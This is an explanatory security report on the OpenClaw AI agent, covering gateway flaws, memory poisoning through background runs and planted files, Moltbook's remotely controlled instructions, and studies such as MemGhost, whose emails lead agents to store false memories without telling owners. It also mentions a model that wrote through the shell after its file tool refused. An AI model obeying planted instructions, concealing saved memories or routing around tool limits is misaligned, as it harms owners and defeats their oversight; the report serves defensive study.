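Attackers could reach an agent on a laptop without an open port by going through the owner's browser. The browser runs on the same machine as the gateway and loads pages written by strangers, and two flaws that OpenClaw's developers fixed in early 2026 let those pages reach the agent.

The vulnerability CVE-2026-25253 was in the web page that owners use to control their agents. When opened from a link, the page immediately connected to the gateway address in that link and sent it the owner's stored token, so an attacker could steal the token with a prepared link. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the attacker could then loosen the agent's sandbox and tool settings and run commands on the owner's computer. This worked even if the gateway listened only locally, because the owner's own browser made the outgoing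 connection. The owner had to have logged in to the control page before and then opened the attacker's link or website.

OpenClaw's developers fixed this flaw in late January by adding a prompt to the page for the owner to confirm any new gateway address. The official record appeared on February 1 and GitHub's advisory on February 2, while the University of Toronto dates the disclosure to February 3. Owners who installed updates promptly had the fix before any of these dates.

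Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes the other flaw, ClawJacked, which let a malicious web page reach the agent without a stolen token. Browsers block most of what a website could do on a visitor's computer, but they let a page open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to a program there. A malicious page could use one to connect to the gateway and guess the owner's password. The gateway limited wrong guesses from other machines but not from its own, and Oasis Security's test page made hundreds per second. After a correct guess, the gateway registered the page as a trusted device, because it approved all local devices automatically. The page could then give the agent orders, read its settings and logs, and list the owner's other connected devices.

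The developers made these exceptions because OpenClaw's command-line program, Mac app and dashboard all connect from the owner's computer, and constant checks on them would be a nuisance. Oasis Security thinks the designers hadn't considered that a website's code also connects from there. With an always-on gateway, the attack could happen whenever the owner was browsing, even if nobody was using the agent. An attacker who could give the agent orders could presumably also have made it schedule a job that would keep running after the owner closed the page.

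Kodem's *CVE-2026-32025* calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". It affected owners who logged in with a password, and guessing would have failed against a long random token. Kodem rates it medium severity, while OpenClaw's developers rate it high. Oasis Security, which sells software for controlling what agents can access, demonstrated the attack in its lab and did not report seeing it used against anyone.

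Oasis Security published its account of the ClawJacked flaw on February 26, 2026, and says the developers released a fix within 24 hours of its report. It gives 2026.2.25 as the first safe version, as do NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* (the official US record) and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.25*. Paganini (2026), in *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*, gives 2026.2.26 instead. Li and colleagues apply the name ClawJacked to CVE-2026-25253, but VulnCheck credits CVE-2026-32025 to an Oasis Security researcher, so ClawJacked is almost certainly CVE-2026-32025.

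### What the advisory counts measure

Neither of these attacks needed the model to make a mistake to get in, and the same is true of most of OpenClaw's published flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories (notices describing a flaw) from January 31 to April 15, 2026. The gateway accounted for 121 of them and the channels to messaging services for 119, together just over half. Another 77 concerned the filter that decides which commands may run, and 69 the step that passes the model's requests to tools. Only 11 concerned the model's context, the text it reads. Most of the rest involved sandboxes or add-ons.

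Programmers already knew about many of these kinds of flaws twenty years ago. An owner could tell OpenClaw to accept messages from "alice" on the chat service Nextcloud Talk, and OpenClaw checked that name against the sender's display name, which any user can change to "alice". On Telegram, someone who gave up a username could unknowingly pass on access to its next holder. Different developers had written the connection to each service, and several made the same mistake independently. The command filter compared the text of a command with a list, but a shell accepts the same command written in more than one way.

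Such flaws are often easy to repair. For Nextcloud Talk, the developers removed the comparison with display names and kept the one with each account's permanent ID. Simple repairs like this help owners who update, and they suggest that more careful conventional engineering would have prevented a large share of the 470.

Misled models may cause more than 11 of the 470 problems, because Suwansathit and colleagues classified each flaw by the part of the software where it occurred. They also traced how three gateway flaws, used together, could let a single request by the model lead to full control of the owner's computer. An attacker could use prompt injection to trigger that request, but all three are classified as gateway flaws. The figure of 11 also partly reflects what the project accepts as a vulnerability, since its developers close reports that describe only prompt injection.

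Advisory counts also depend on how many people are looking. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories by February 16, other researchers reported 150 more by the end of the month, and another 247 followed by mid-April. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw's sudden popularity made it an unusually visible target before it had a mature way of handling reports. Between their February and April tallies, the command filter's share of advisories fell from 24% to 16% and the channels' share rose from 18% to 25%, which may reflect where researchers looked next as much as the code itself.

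Raw totals can also overstate the risk. Kaspersky cites a January audit that listed 512 vulnerabilities, eight of them critical. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* cites a review of what appears to be the same audit, and that review found none of eight claims exploitable. But the review covered the code as it stood at the time, and many owners were running older versions.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines complaints instead of advisories. It covers 162 Reddit posts, selected from more than 25,000 written between January and July 2026, and 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page. The researchers gave these reports 521 labels from a standard list of software weaknesses, often several to one report. Access problems, such as missing logins and excessive permissions, made up 35.3% of the labels, leaks of sensitive data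 18.4%, and injection 16.7%. Network problems made up only 4.2%, but this understates how often people complained about exposed gateways, because the researchers counted many of those complaints as access problems. The injection category combines prompt injection with ordinary failures to check input.

Akhond and colleagues state that a label records evidence of a type of weakness, not a flaw they confirmed to be exploitable. Some of the reports also repeat news that owners had seen rather than describe problems they had themselves. In one Reddit post quoted in the paper, a user warns of more than 900 exposed gateways, a figure that very likely comes from @fmdz387's scan in late January.

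These totals are little help in choosing between OpenClaw and a less famous agent, because an agent with fewer advisories might have fewer flaws or just fewer people looking for them.

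## What happens when an agent reads outside content with nobody watching?

An outsider may also be able to influence an agent with just a false statement, if the agent reads it, treats it as true and later acts on it. The outsider doesn't need to connect to the agent, steal a token or hide a command in an email. Suppose one message in the school-calendar run says, wrongly, that term now ends a week early. The message contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for prompt injection has nothing to detect. The agent classes the news as not urgent and sends no alert. Three days later the owner asks it to book a family holiday, and it picks dates in what is actually the last week of term.

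### Reading on a timer and reading on request

If the owner had asked when term ended, the agent would probably have given the date and mentioned the email, and the owner might have noticed that the sender was not the school. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the owner loses that chance when the same text arrives during a scheduled check. The owner never sees the message, but its text joins the conversation that the agent will use for the owner's next question. If the agent then writes the date into its notes, it may leave out where the date came from. When the owner later asks about holidays, the false date looks like something the agent already knows, which the paper calls "source laundering".

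*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examined OpenClaw's code as it stood on April 27, 2026, and found that the software wraps incoming outside text in markers and puts a security warning in front of it. Only the model reads the markers, though. No later part of the software checks them before the agent acts, and a sentence the model writes in its own words doesn't carry them.

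Maloyan and Namiot trace a possible consequence through OpenClaw's code. A stranger emails a tip about a "daily health check" that includes a web address, and the agent summarises the tip in a note. Days later the owner, who liked the idea, asks the agent to set it up. The agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the stranger's address, and OpenClaw treats the job as the owner's own request. They show that the code permits this, but they have not measured how often a model would do it. They add that OpenClaw's developers rejected an earlier proposal for similar defences because it lacked evidence.

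### Moltbook, a feed for agents

Many agents can end up reading the same outside text on a schedule, as happened on Moltbook, a forum laid out like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to read. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw. Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March.

Under the site's installation instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, each agent was to add an item to its heartbeat checklist. If at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch a file from Moltbook's website and follow it. Whoever controlled that file could therefore give new instructions to every agent that had added the item. Willison said people had better hope the site's owner never abused this or lost control of the site. ClawHub, the public directory of OpenClaw skills, flags a Moltbook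 skill as suspicious for much the same reason, although it lists the skill as plausibly an ordinary social-network client.

Moltbook's security failed within days of its launch. On January 31 the news site 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take over any agent's account. The security company Wiz found that a key in the site's public code gave full access to about 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. The key also let its user change data, so an outsider could presumably have rewritten posts that agents were about to read. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz and, according to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), restarted on February 3.

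About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, so the number of computers polling the site was far lower than 1.5 million. People could also post through an agent's account, so it is unclear how much of the content came from agents, though this makes little difference to an agent reading the feed.

For *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 Moltbook posts from January 28 to February 13. The model labelled 18.3% of them harmful, but most of those were in a "manipulative" category that 10a Labs acknowledges may be too broad. The 1.48% labelled malicious is a firmer figure because a security specialist also reviewed those posts. They tried, for example, to collect passwords or get agents to run commands or install untrusted skills. An agent that read 20 posts at random would see at least one malicious post on about one visit in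 four. Actual exposure would differ because spammers posted in bursts of up to 5,000 posts a minute and the site's ranking determined what an agent saw first.

Commands hidden in posts seem to have made up a small share of the attacks on Moltbook. *Agents in the Wild*, a separate study by Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), covered nine days of the site and classed 31.9% of attacks as social engineering and 3.7% as prompt injection. The heartbeat researchers cite this work as evidence that social engineering is more effective than prompt injection. But the percentages appear to be shares of the attacks that people or agents posted, so they don't measure how many agents fell for them.

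### The heartbeat study

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents fall for ordinary false claims. They considered email and work chat more damaging channels, but chose a forum because a single low-effort post there can reach many agents. Testing on Moltbook would have exposed other people's agents to the false posts, so they built an isolated replica called MissClaw from Moltbook's open-source code and started every run with a fresh community.

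The readers were five OpenClaw agents with the same tools and the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. They differed only in a persona file that made each one bold, cheerful, curious, wise or sceptical. The researchers wrote nine scenarios, three in each of three domains:

- **Software.** A post recommended a version of a real login package that had a known security flaw, and described it as ready for production.
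- **Finance.** A post compared two invented cryptocurrency services and promoted the one with an undisclosed weakness.
- **Academic references.** A post praised a paper that did not exist, complete with plausible authors and a conference.

None of the posts contained a hidden command. After the agent had read a post during a background run, the researchers asked it a related question, such as which version of the package a team should install. They counted the agent as misled if it recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or cited the invented paper.

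In the same conversation, and with the most persuasive posts, the bold agent failed 61% of the time, the cheerful one 58%, the curious and wise ones 50% each, and the sceptical one 17%. The "up to 61%" in the paper's abstract is the result for the worst persona, and the average for all five was 47%. The bold agent's file suggested answering warnings with "Life's too short to play it safe!", and the sceptical agent's file included an instruction always to ask for a source, so these two personas nearly determined their own results. Still, owners do write such files, and few would guess that a cheerful tone might make an agent easier to fool.

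The researchers varied who had posted the claim and what the comments said. Apparent agreement among commenters mattered more than the poster's authority. The effect fell sharply when a moderator made the claim but at least one comment raised a doubt, though much of it remained when an ordinary account made the claim and every comment agreed. This favours attackers, who may never become moderators but can easily open five accounts. On Moltbook, one person could run dozens.

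Letting the agents search the web while they answered lowered the average failure rate only slightly, from 47% to 44%. Searching was optional, and some agents trusted the forum anyway. In finance, the failure rate rose from 48% to 55%, but the percentages suggest that each figure comes from only about 60 runs, so the rise may be due to chance.

### From one conversation into the next

The researchers then tested whether a false claim could persist after the conversation ended. They again used the most persuasive posts, then gave the agent some unrelated tasks. They ended the session in one of five ways, ranging from no request to save memories to an explicit instruction to review the whole session and update the memory file. None of the requests mentioned the forum. The researchers then opened a new conversation and asked the related question.

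A further test made the agent's reading more realistic. The agent browsed a community of 20 posts, only one of them false, instead of going straight to the false post. Harmless posts kept arriving, and OpenClaw could also trim older web text from the conversation, as it normally does.

| Save request | False post only: saved | Misled later | Misled later, with web search | One post in 20: saved | Misled later | Misled later, with web search |
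|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 11% | 18% | 11% | 4% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 22% | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| Review everything and update the memory file | 91% | 76% | 42% | 29% | 18% | 11% |

The 76% figure is the one most likely to be quoted, and it needs the most qualification. In that test, the agent went directly to the false post, found only agreement there, and then received an unusually thorough save request. With a casual hint to jot down anything interesting, which is probably closer to what owners type, the figure was 18%. In the mixed feed it was 4%, apparently two runs out of 45.

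The zero results also need careful interpretation, because OpenClaw can start a save without the owner. When a long conversation nears the limit of what the model can hold, the software may prompt the model to store lasting memories before it condenses the older text. Zhang and colleagues describe this step but report no separate measurement of it. An owner who keeps one conversation going for weeks might therefore get false notes without asking the agent to save anything.

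Web search helped more in a new conversation than in the original one, but the benefit varied by subject. After the strongest save request, it cut the failure rate from 73% to 20% in finance but only from 80% to 60% in software, even though public security notices would have given the agent the right answer.

The mixed feed weakened the effect considerably but didn't remove it. Finance was again the worst domain. After the strongest request, the agent saved the false financial claim in 60% of runs and later acted on it in 33%. Trimming may have helped, but many owners don't have it. According to OpenClaw's documentation from August 2026, trimming is on by default only with Anthropic's models, which the study used. With other providers, owners have to turn it on themselves.

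### How much weight the figures can bear

The study shows that an agent can pick up a plausible lie during a background run and repeat it in a later conversation. Its percentages are a poor guide to what happens on an ordinary laptop today, because all five agents used one small model and ran the January 24, 2026 version of the software, which predates Moltbook. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers, so it may have overlooked mistakes that it tends to make itself. This is probably a minor problem, since the researchers checked a sample by hand and most verdicts depended on something concrete, such as a version number.

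A larger gap between the experiment and real life is that the later question always matched the false post. A real attacker doesn't know whether an owner is about to upgrade a login package or stake some cryptocurrency, so most lies saved in agents' notes would never be used. But the attacker can reach thousands of agents with one post and needs only a few of their owners to ask a matching question. The test posts were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted them to a particular agent might do better.

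The study also has no comparison group of agents that read the same posts at the owner's request, so it cannot show that a model is easier to fool when a timer starts the run.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the heartbeat study on a newer model, but a related experiment makes the comparison that study lacked. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents a routine task, such as processing unread mail and updating their memory, with one false claim among the useful facts. The task came as a chat message in half the trials and from the heartbeat checklist in the other half. They then started a fresh copy of OpenClaw that had only the saved files and gave it an ordinary request.

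The attacker used four false claims. An email said company rules required certain outgoing messages to be blind-copied to an outside address, and a chat post named an extra channel for status updates. A forum answer said a product's official documentation had moved to a new site, and a marketplace listing named a false shop as the place to buy a product. The table shows how often the agent, with no added defence, later did what the attacker wanted.

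| Model | Task from a chat message | Task from the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 42 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Total | 191 of 240 (80%) | 181 of 240 (75%) |

The timer made no clear difference to how the models behaved. The risk of background reading more likely comes from the owner's absence, which this experiment could not test because neither condition included an owner. In real use, an owner who had just asked for a summary of the mail might have read it and objected to the strange address.

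These rates are higher than those of the heartbeat study, but the two studies measured different things. Ma and colleagues told the agents to update their memory, and two of their claims were standing rules about where to send messages, which are closer to instructions than a bad software recommendation is. The documentation and shopping claims are more comparable to what the heartbeat study tested. When the agents ran on a schedule, those two claims succeeded in 80 of 120 trials. With GPT-5.5, they succeeded in only 9 of 30, and the shopping claim in only 1 of 15. Newer models are evidently still vulnerable, though some resist certain false claims quite well.

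Training a model to spot hidden commands may not help much against lies that contain none. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested several models against social engineering, with and without added prompt injection. On one of its risk measures, GPT-6 did best against social engineering alone, at 16.9%, but its score rose to 42.5% with injection added. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the injected text made it more cautious, which a lie alone would not do.

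### Keeping track of the source

If the problem is that agents lose track of where information came from, one remedy is to record its source. Ma and colleagues built a system that writes every outside claim, with its source, into a separate low-trust file. A gatekeeper process moves a claim into the agent's working memory only if trusted information supports it. The attacks succeeded in 6 of 480 trials with this system and in 372 of 480 without it.

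Recording the source of each claim provided only a small part of the protection. When the researchers kept the source records but removed the gatekeeper, so that every claim went straight into working memory, 34 of 60 attacks still succeeded, compared with 50 of 60 on unmodified OpenClaw. Evidently, a model can still act on a malicious note even when the note names its source. The full system took more than twice as long in one test and cost about 1.7 times as much to run. It is a prototype that its own designers tested, and OpenClaw does not include it.

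### What OpenClaw has changed

OpenClaw's developers partly fixed the problem soon after the version used in the heartbeat study. A code change titled *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns*, made in response to a report from February 16, 2026, deletes a background run from the conversation if it ended with nothing to report. This would have removed the false term date from the owner's conversation, unless the agent had also saved the date in its notes.

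The deletion covers only runs that ended with the all-clear code word, an empty reply or a repeat of an earlier alert. If the same check had also found a real reminder from the dentist and passed it on, everything it had read, including the false date, would have stayed. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun their tests after the change, but they argue that the risk remains as long as background runs share the owner's conversation.

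The Proactive check still shares it by default, and it is unclear whether quiet runs are still deleted under the new job. The change does leave a better record, since the Proactive check has a run history like any other job, whereas OpenClaw's documentation stated as late as August that heartbeats never created task records. But according to OpenClaw, a check can record a result without messaging the owner, so an owner who never opens the history may still know nothing about it.

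Owners can move their checks out of the main conversation by choosing isolated runs. OpenClaw also offers a "current" style, in which the agent runs separately, reads a limited part of the recent conversation and adds only its final visible reply. Both keep the full text of a stranger's email out of the main conversation, where the owner later asks questions. But with the "current" style, the agent's summary of that email can still enter that conversation, and it may not mention the sender. An isolated check has less information about what the owner is waiting for, which is presumably why the developers didn't make it the default.

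In both styles, the check and the main conversation share the agent's files. During an isolated check, the agent can still write the false date into notes that it will read in the main conversation. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, saved files alone carried a false claim into a fresh session.

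## Why do the files an agent writes matter for security?

The false term date could survive into a new session because an agent rereads some of its files at the start of each one. Some of these files contain facts, others contain instructions for how the model should behave and what it should do next, and the agent can write to nearly all of them. An outsider who gets one sentence into the right file may be able to influence later sessions without reaching the agent again.

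### What is on the disk

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the files that shape OpenClaw's behaviour into skills, which determine what the agent can do; identity files, which describe its character, rules and owner; and memory, which holds what it has learned. OpenClaw also stores settings, schedules, transcripts and credentials. The file names in the table date from early 2026.

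| Content | Example | When it takes effect again |
|---|---|---|
| Character and rules | SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, AGENTS.md | Every session |
| Facts about the owner | USER.md | Every session |
| Long-term memory | MEMORY.md | Every session |
| Daily notes | One dated file per day | When the agent looks them up |
| Checklist for scheduled checks | HEARTBEAT.md | Every session and every check |
| Settings | openclaw.json | When the gateway starts |
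| Schedules | The gateway's job list | When a job comes due |
| Transcripts | Saved conversations | When a conversation continues |
| Credentials | API keys, tokens, the device's private key | When the software logs in somewhere |

Later versions store some of this differently, but the contents still do the same work.

How dangerous a bad entry is depends largely on when the agent reads the file, which the last column shows. A false line in a daily note does nothing until the agent looks that note up, but the same line in the long-term memory file reaches the model in every session, whatever the owner asks about.

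### Files that work like startup programs

Malware often adds itself to the list of programs that an operating system starts automatically, so it runs again after every restart. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, argue that an agent's memory and settings files play the same role, since they load at every start and the agent can write to them. The researchers looked in today's agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found none for 65, most of them protections. For stored notes, the missing protections include a review before saving, a limit on which tasks can read a note, and a way to roll back a change.

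The researchers also tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. With approval prompts turned off, all three could change their own settings files, though the researchers did not check whether the programs then obeyed the new settings. A note saved in one session appeared in the model's input in the next. Deleting the note's file did not remove the copy of its text in the session transcript.

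An attacker could also use the transcripts to mislead an agent. When the researchers added a forged entry to a saved conversation and resumed it, all three programs presented the entry to the model as something the user had typed, in all 24 runs. Li and colleagues don't consider this an exploit, because an attacker must already be able to write to the user's files. However, a misled agent often has that ability, and two of the three agents could rewrite their own transcripts.

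None of these tests involved OpenClaw. Many used a script in place of the model, so they show what the software permits but not how often a model would do it.

The comparison with startup programs is also limited because an operating system runs a startup program every time, whereas a model may ignore a sentence in its notes. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model follows such sentences, using a live OpenClaw agent connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. They tested 12 harmful actions, such as leaking private data or issuing an unauthorised refund, and counted an attack as failed if the agent stopped to ask for confirmation.

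With unaltered files, the agent carried out the harmful action in 10.0% to 36.7% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers tried to plant a false memory, the rate rose to 44.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Altered identity files had a somewhat smaller effect. Even when the false memory was certain to be in place, Opus 4.6 acted on it only 60% of the time, so a planted note is less reliable than a planted program. But a note that loads in every session gives the attacker repeated chances to succeed.

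The researchers sent their prompts over Telegram, apparently through the owner's chat. Their figures therefore show what happens once a bad entry is in the files, but provide little evidence of how easily a stranger could put it there.

### From a web page to a standing order

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one way a stranger can change an agent's files. The researchers work at HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI. In the demonstration, a user asks OpenClaw to summarise a web page, and text in the page misleads the model into running a command that adds instructions to HEARTBEAT.md. From then on, the agent checks the researchers' server every 30 minutes for new tasks and carries them out. In one task, it sent them the user's API keys and tokens.

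The attack began in an ordinary conversation with the user present, and only its later stages ran in the background. Closing the page or opening a new chat would not have ended it, because each new session and each scheduled check read the same file. Attackers normally need malware to keep this kind of control over a computer, but this attack persisted through a few lines of plain English in a file where the owner might have written similar ones.

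McCauley and colleagues did not report how often the attack worked or which model they used. Their demonstration predates the Proactive check, but the agent can rewrite that check's private note too, so a similar attack may still be possible.

### Settings that the model could change

A changed setting can do more harm than a changed note, because the gateway applies its settings however the model behaves. OpenClaw's developers fixed a flaw in the guard on these settings in version 2026.4.23. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the developers maintained the list of protected settings by hand, and it fell behind as the software gained new ones. A misled model with access to the gateway tool could make changes that would survive a restart, affecting command execution, network connections, credential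 forwarding and the owner's policy controls.

The short list of changes that OpenClaw now permits covers only a few prompt and model settings and the rules for responding to mentions.

The guard protects only one route to the settings, and an agent that can run shell commands under the owner's account could presumably edit the settings file directly. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw, when run outside a sandbox, can reach its own program code, so prompt injection could in theory switch off security features altogether. Li and colleagues saw a harmless workaround of this kind in Gemini CLI. In four of five runs, its file tool refused to write outside the project folder, and the model then wrote the file through the shell.

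### Planting a memory with one email

HiddenLayer's attack depended on a shell command, which a sandbox or an approval prompt might have stopped. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) tests an attack that needs only the agent's ordinary ability to read mail and take notes.

The researchers gave each agent an inbox with several harmless emails and one malicious one. The attack fully succeeded only if the agent saved a false memory, its visible reply showed no sign of the attack, and the memory affected its answer to a question in a later session. They wrote 108 such cases, with consequences for health, money, the accuracy of information, computer security and daily work.

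The attacker could send only one email and never saw how the agent reacted. The researchers trained a small language model called MemGhost to write these emails, using a simulated agent and rewarding the model when the agent saved the false memory without mentioning it. They trained MemGhost on 52 of the cases and tested it on the other 56. The two Claude models ran in an agent built with Claude Code's development kit, and the other models ran in OpenClaw.

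| Model | Background: saved | Background: full success | Foreground: saved | Foreground: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |

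With every model, attacks succeeded more often in background runs than in conversations. The main reason was that the agent's replies in conversations more often revealed the attack, except with Sonnet 4.6, where it was that the model saved more false memories in background runs. Replies revealed the attack most often with MiniMax-M2.5, which tends to include its reasoning in them. Zhang and colleagues point out that models trained to work quietly may therefore also hide such attacks better.

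Emails that simply told the agent to save something and keep silent never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. MemGhost's emails looked like routine updates that an assistant would normally keep. They also got agents to save false memories when no one had asked them to save anything, whereas the agents in the heartbeat study saved nothing unless asked.

The weakness extended beyond OpenClaw and text files. With GPT-5.4, background attacks fully succeeded in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw, a smaller agent that runs in containers, and in 82.1% on Hermes Agent. Replacing the memory files with a database called Mem0 did not help, with a rate of 85.7% on both OpenClaw and Hermes.

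The researchers then tried three existing defences. DataSentinel, which scans incoming text for injected instructions, missed 92% of the malicious emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still saved the false memory in 49% of cases. AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of an agent's actions, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude-based agent.

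A simple request from the user exposed the attack more effectively. When the user added "tell me what you checked and what actions you took", full success on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the owner would have had to notice the disclosure in the agent's reply and delete the entry. An owner could add the same sentence to a scheduled check, but would then receive up to 48 reports a day.

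These rates probably overstate the danger of an ordinary malicious email. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so no spam filter could catch it. The researchers also kept only the 108 of 200 cases in which inserting the false memory directly changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. As in the heartbeat study, the later question always matched the planted memory. However, these limitations do not account for how readily the agents saved what a stranger had sent.

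### When somebody copies the files

An infostealer is malware that collects passwords and other valuable files from a computer and sends them to a criminal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an infostealer took an OpenClaw user's files in February 2026. Hudson Rock, which tracks such infections, found the theft and published a first-hand account. The malware took the device's private key, the settings file with the gateway token, the file describing the agent's character, and the agent's memory files.

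Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack* describes a suspected variant of the Vidar infostealer that searches for words such as "token" and "private key". The malware was not looking for OpenClaw in particular, but OpenClaw's folder matched its search. OpenClaw keeps its secrets unencrypted by default, so the thief did not have to decrypt them.

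The thief could use the stolen token to connect to the agent only if the gateway was reachable from outside, which it usually isn't on a home laptop. The private key could let the thief impersonate the owner's device. Hudson Rock did not report that anyone had used the token or the key. It expected the memory files to contain private messages, calendar entries and daily logs, which, unlike a password, the owner cannot change after a theft.

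Memory files can also contain passwords that nobody meant to save. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 20 test tasks built on ordinary requests, such as reading a project's configuration file to fix a connection and saving the key findings. The agent copies the credentials into its notes along with the findings.

Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would soon build tools specifically for agent files, and there has been some movement in that direction. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Symantec that new versions of the Aoki infostealer take API keys and tokens belonging to coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (Arntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in September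 of thieves who steal browser sessions to use other people's Claude accounts. Both warnings concern access to accounts. Hudson Rock's case appears to be the only published first-hand report of stolen agent memory, so it shows that such theft happens but not how common it is.

### Cleaning up after a bad write

Antivirus software is poorly suited to finding a planted instruction, since a sentence such as "invoices now go to a new address" looks nothing like malware. The agent itself wrote the sentence, and it may write to the same file every day. A scanner also can't compare the file with a correct version, because a memory file is supposed to change. AgentDoG had far more information than a virus scanner would have, but it still missed most of the attacks on OpenClaw.

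A person reading the file has a better chance of spotting a false statement, but has to pick it out from many true ones. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) notes that a poisoned memory is also hard to trace once the text that caused it is gone.

This is why security advice favours rebuilding from a clean copy over deleting the offending line. Deleting the line may also leave a copy in a transcript. *Taming OpenClaw* proposes checking for changes in the agent's behaviour after each memory update and restoring a saved checkpoint if something looks wrong. The owner then loses everything the agent has learned since that checkpoint, including accurate information.

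Restoring files does nothing about copies a thief already has. eSecurity Planet's *Infostealers Target OpenClaw AI Configuration Files* therefore recommends replacing keys and revoking tokens, as well as examining the memory files.

### Keeping memory without leaving it open

People use a personal agent partly because it remembers things, so stopping it from writing to these files as a security measure would make it less useful. For example, an owner who has told the agent that the children are allergic to nuts does not want to repeat this before every grocery order.

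Wang and colleagues tested a milder rule, instructing the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. Harmful changes fell from 87.0% of attempts to 5.0%. Legitimate ones, such as recording a contact's details, fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The models had largely stopped making changes of either kind, rather than learning to tell good ones from bad. In practice, fewer legitimate changes might be lost than these figures suggest, since an owner could approve them. But an owner can't approve requests while asleep, and one who wakes to a long list may approve them all without reading them.

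McCauley and colleagues propose separating instructions from memory. They cite a security rule that a program's instructions must not be changeable while it runs. They want a barrier that the agent cannot bypass, and they want the user to approve changes to its skills, tools and standing instructions. Editable instruction files also have a defensive use. *ClawKeeper* (2026) describes a security tool that writes its own safety rules into AGENTS.md. This can still work if the agent can only read its instructions, as long as the owner installs the rules.

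Safety rules in such a file offer weak protection by themselves. When Wang and colleagues added safety rules to AGENTS.md, attacks through a false memory still succeeded 55.0% of the time with Sonnet 4.5, down from 89.2%. A checklist that the agent loaded at the start of the session and applied before acting reduced the success rate to 17.5%. Making the instructions read-only also leaves the memory file open to changes, and false memories were on average the most effective alteration that Wang and colleagues tested.

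To protect memory, Zhang and colleagues suggest labelling each entry with its source, asking the user to confirm sensitive entries, keeping outside content separate from trusted memory, and logging every change. They did not test these measures, and in the ZoneClaw experiment source labels alone stopped fewer than half of the attacks. Keeping outside content separate looks the most practical for background runs. The agent could save what it reads at night in a separate file that later sessions don't load until the owner has reviewed it. The nut allergy could go straight into memory because the owner typed it.

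## What comes onto the machine when an agent installs add-ons?

An agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so a skill can do harm without first misleading the agent, as a stranger's email would have to. Suppose the owner of the school-calendar agent asks it for a skill that can read the school's PDF newsletters. The agent searches a public registry, chooses a skill that a stranger uploaded and copies it to the laptop. The stranger's instructions are then available in every later session, including the ones that start at night.

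### From the registry to the laptop

An OpenClaw skill is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, with a short description and instructions. Some skills also include scripts. OpenClaw comes with some skills, and most owners get others from the ClawHub registry. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* lists commands for searching the registry, installing a skill and updating all installed skills at once.

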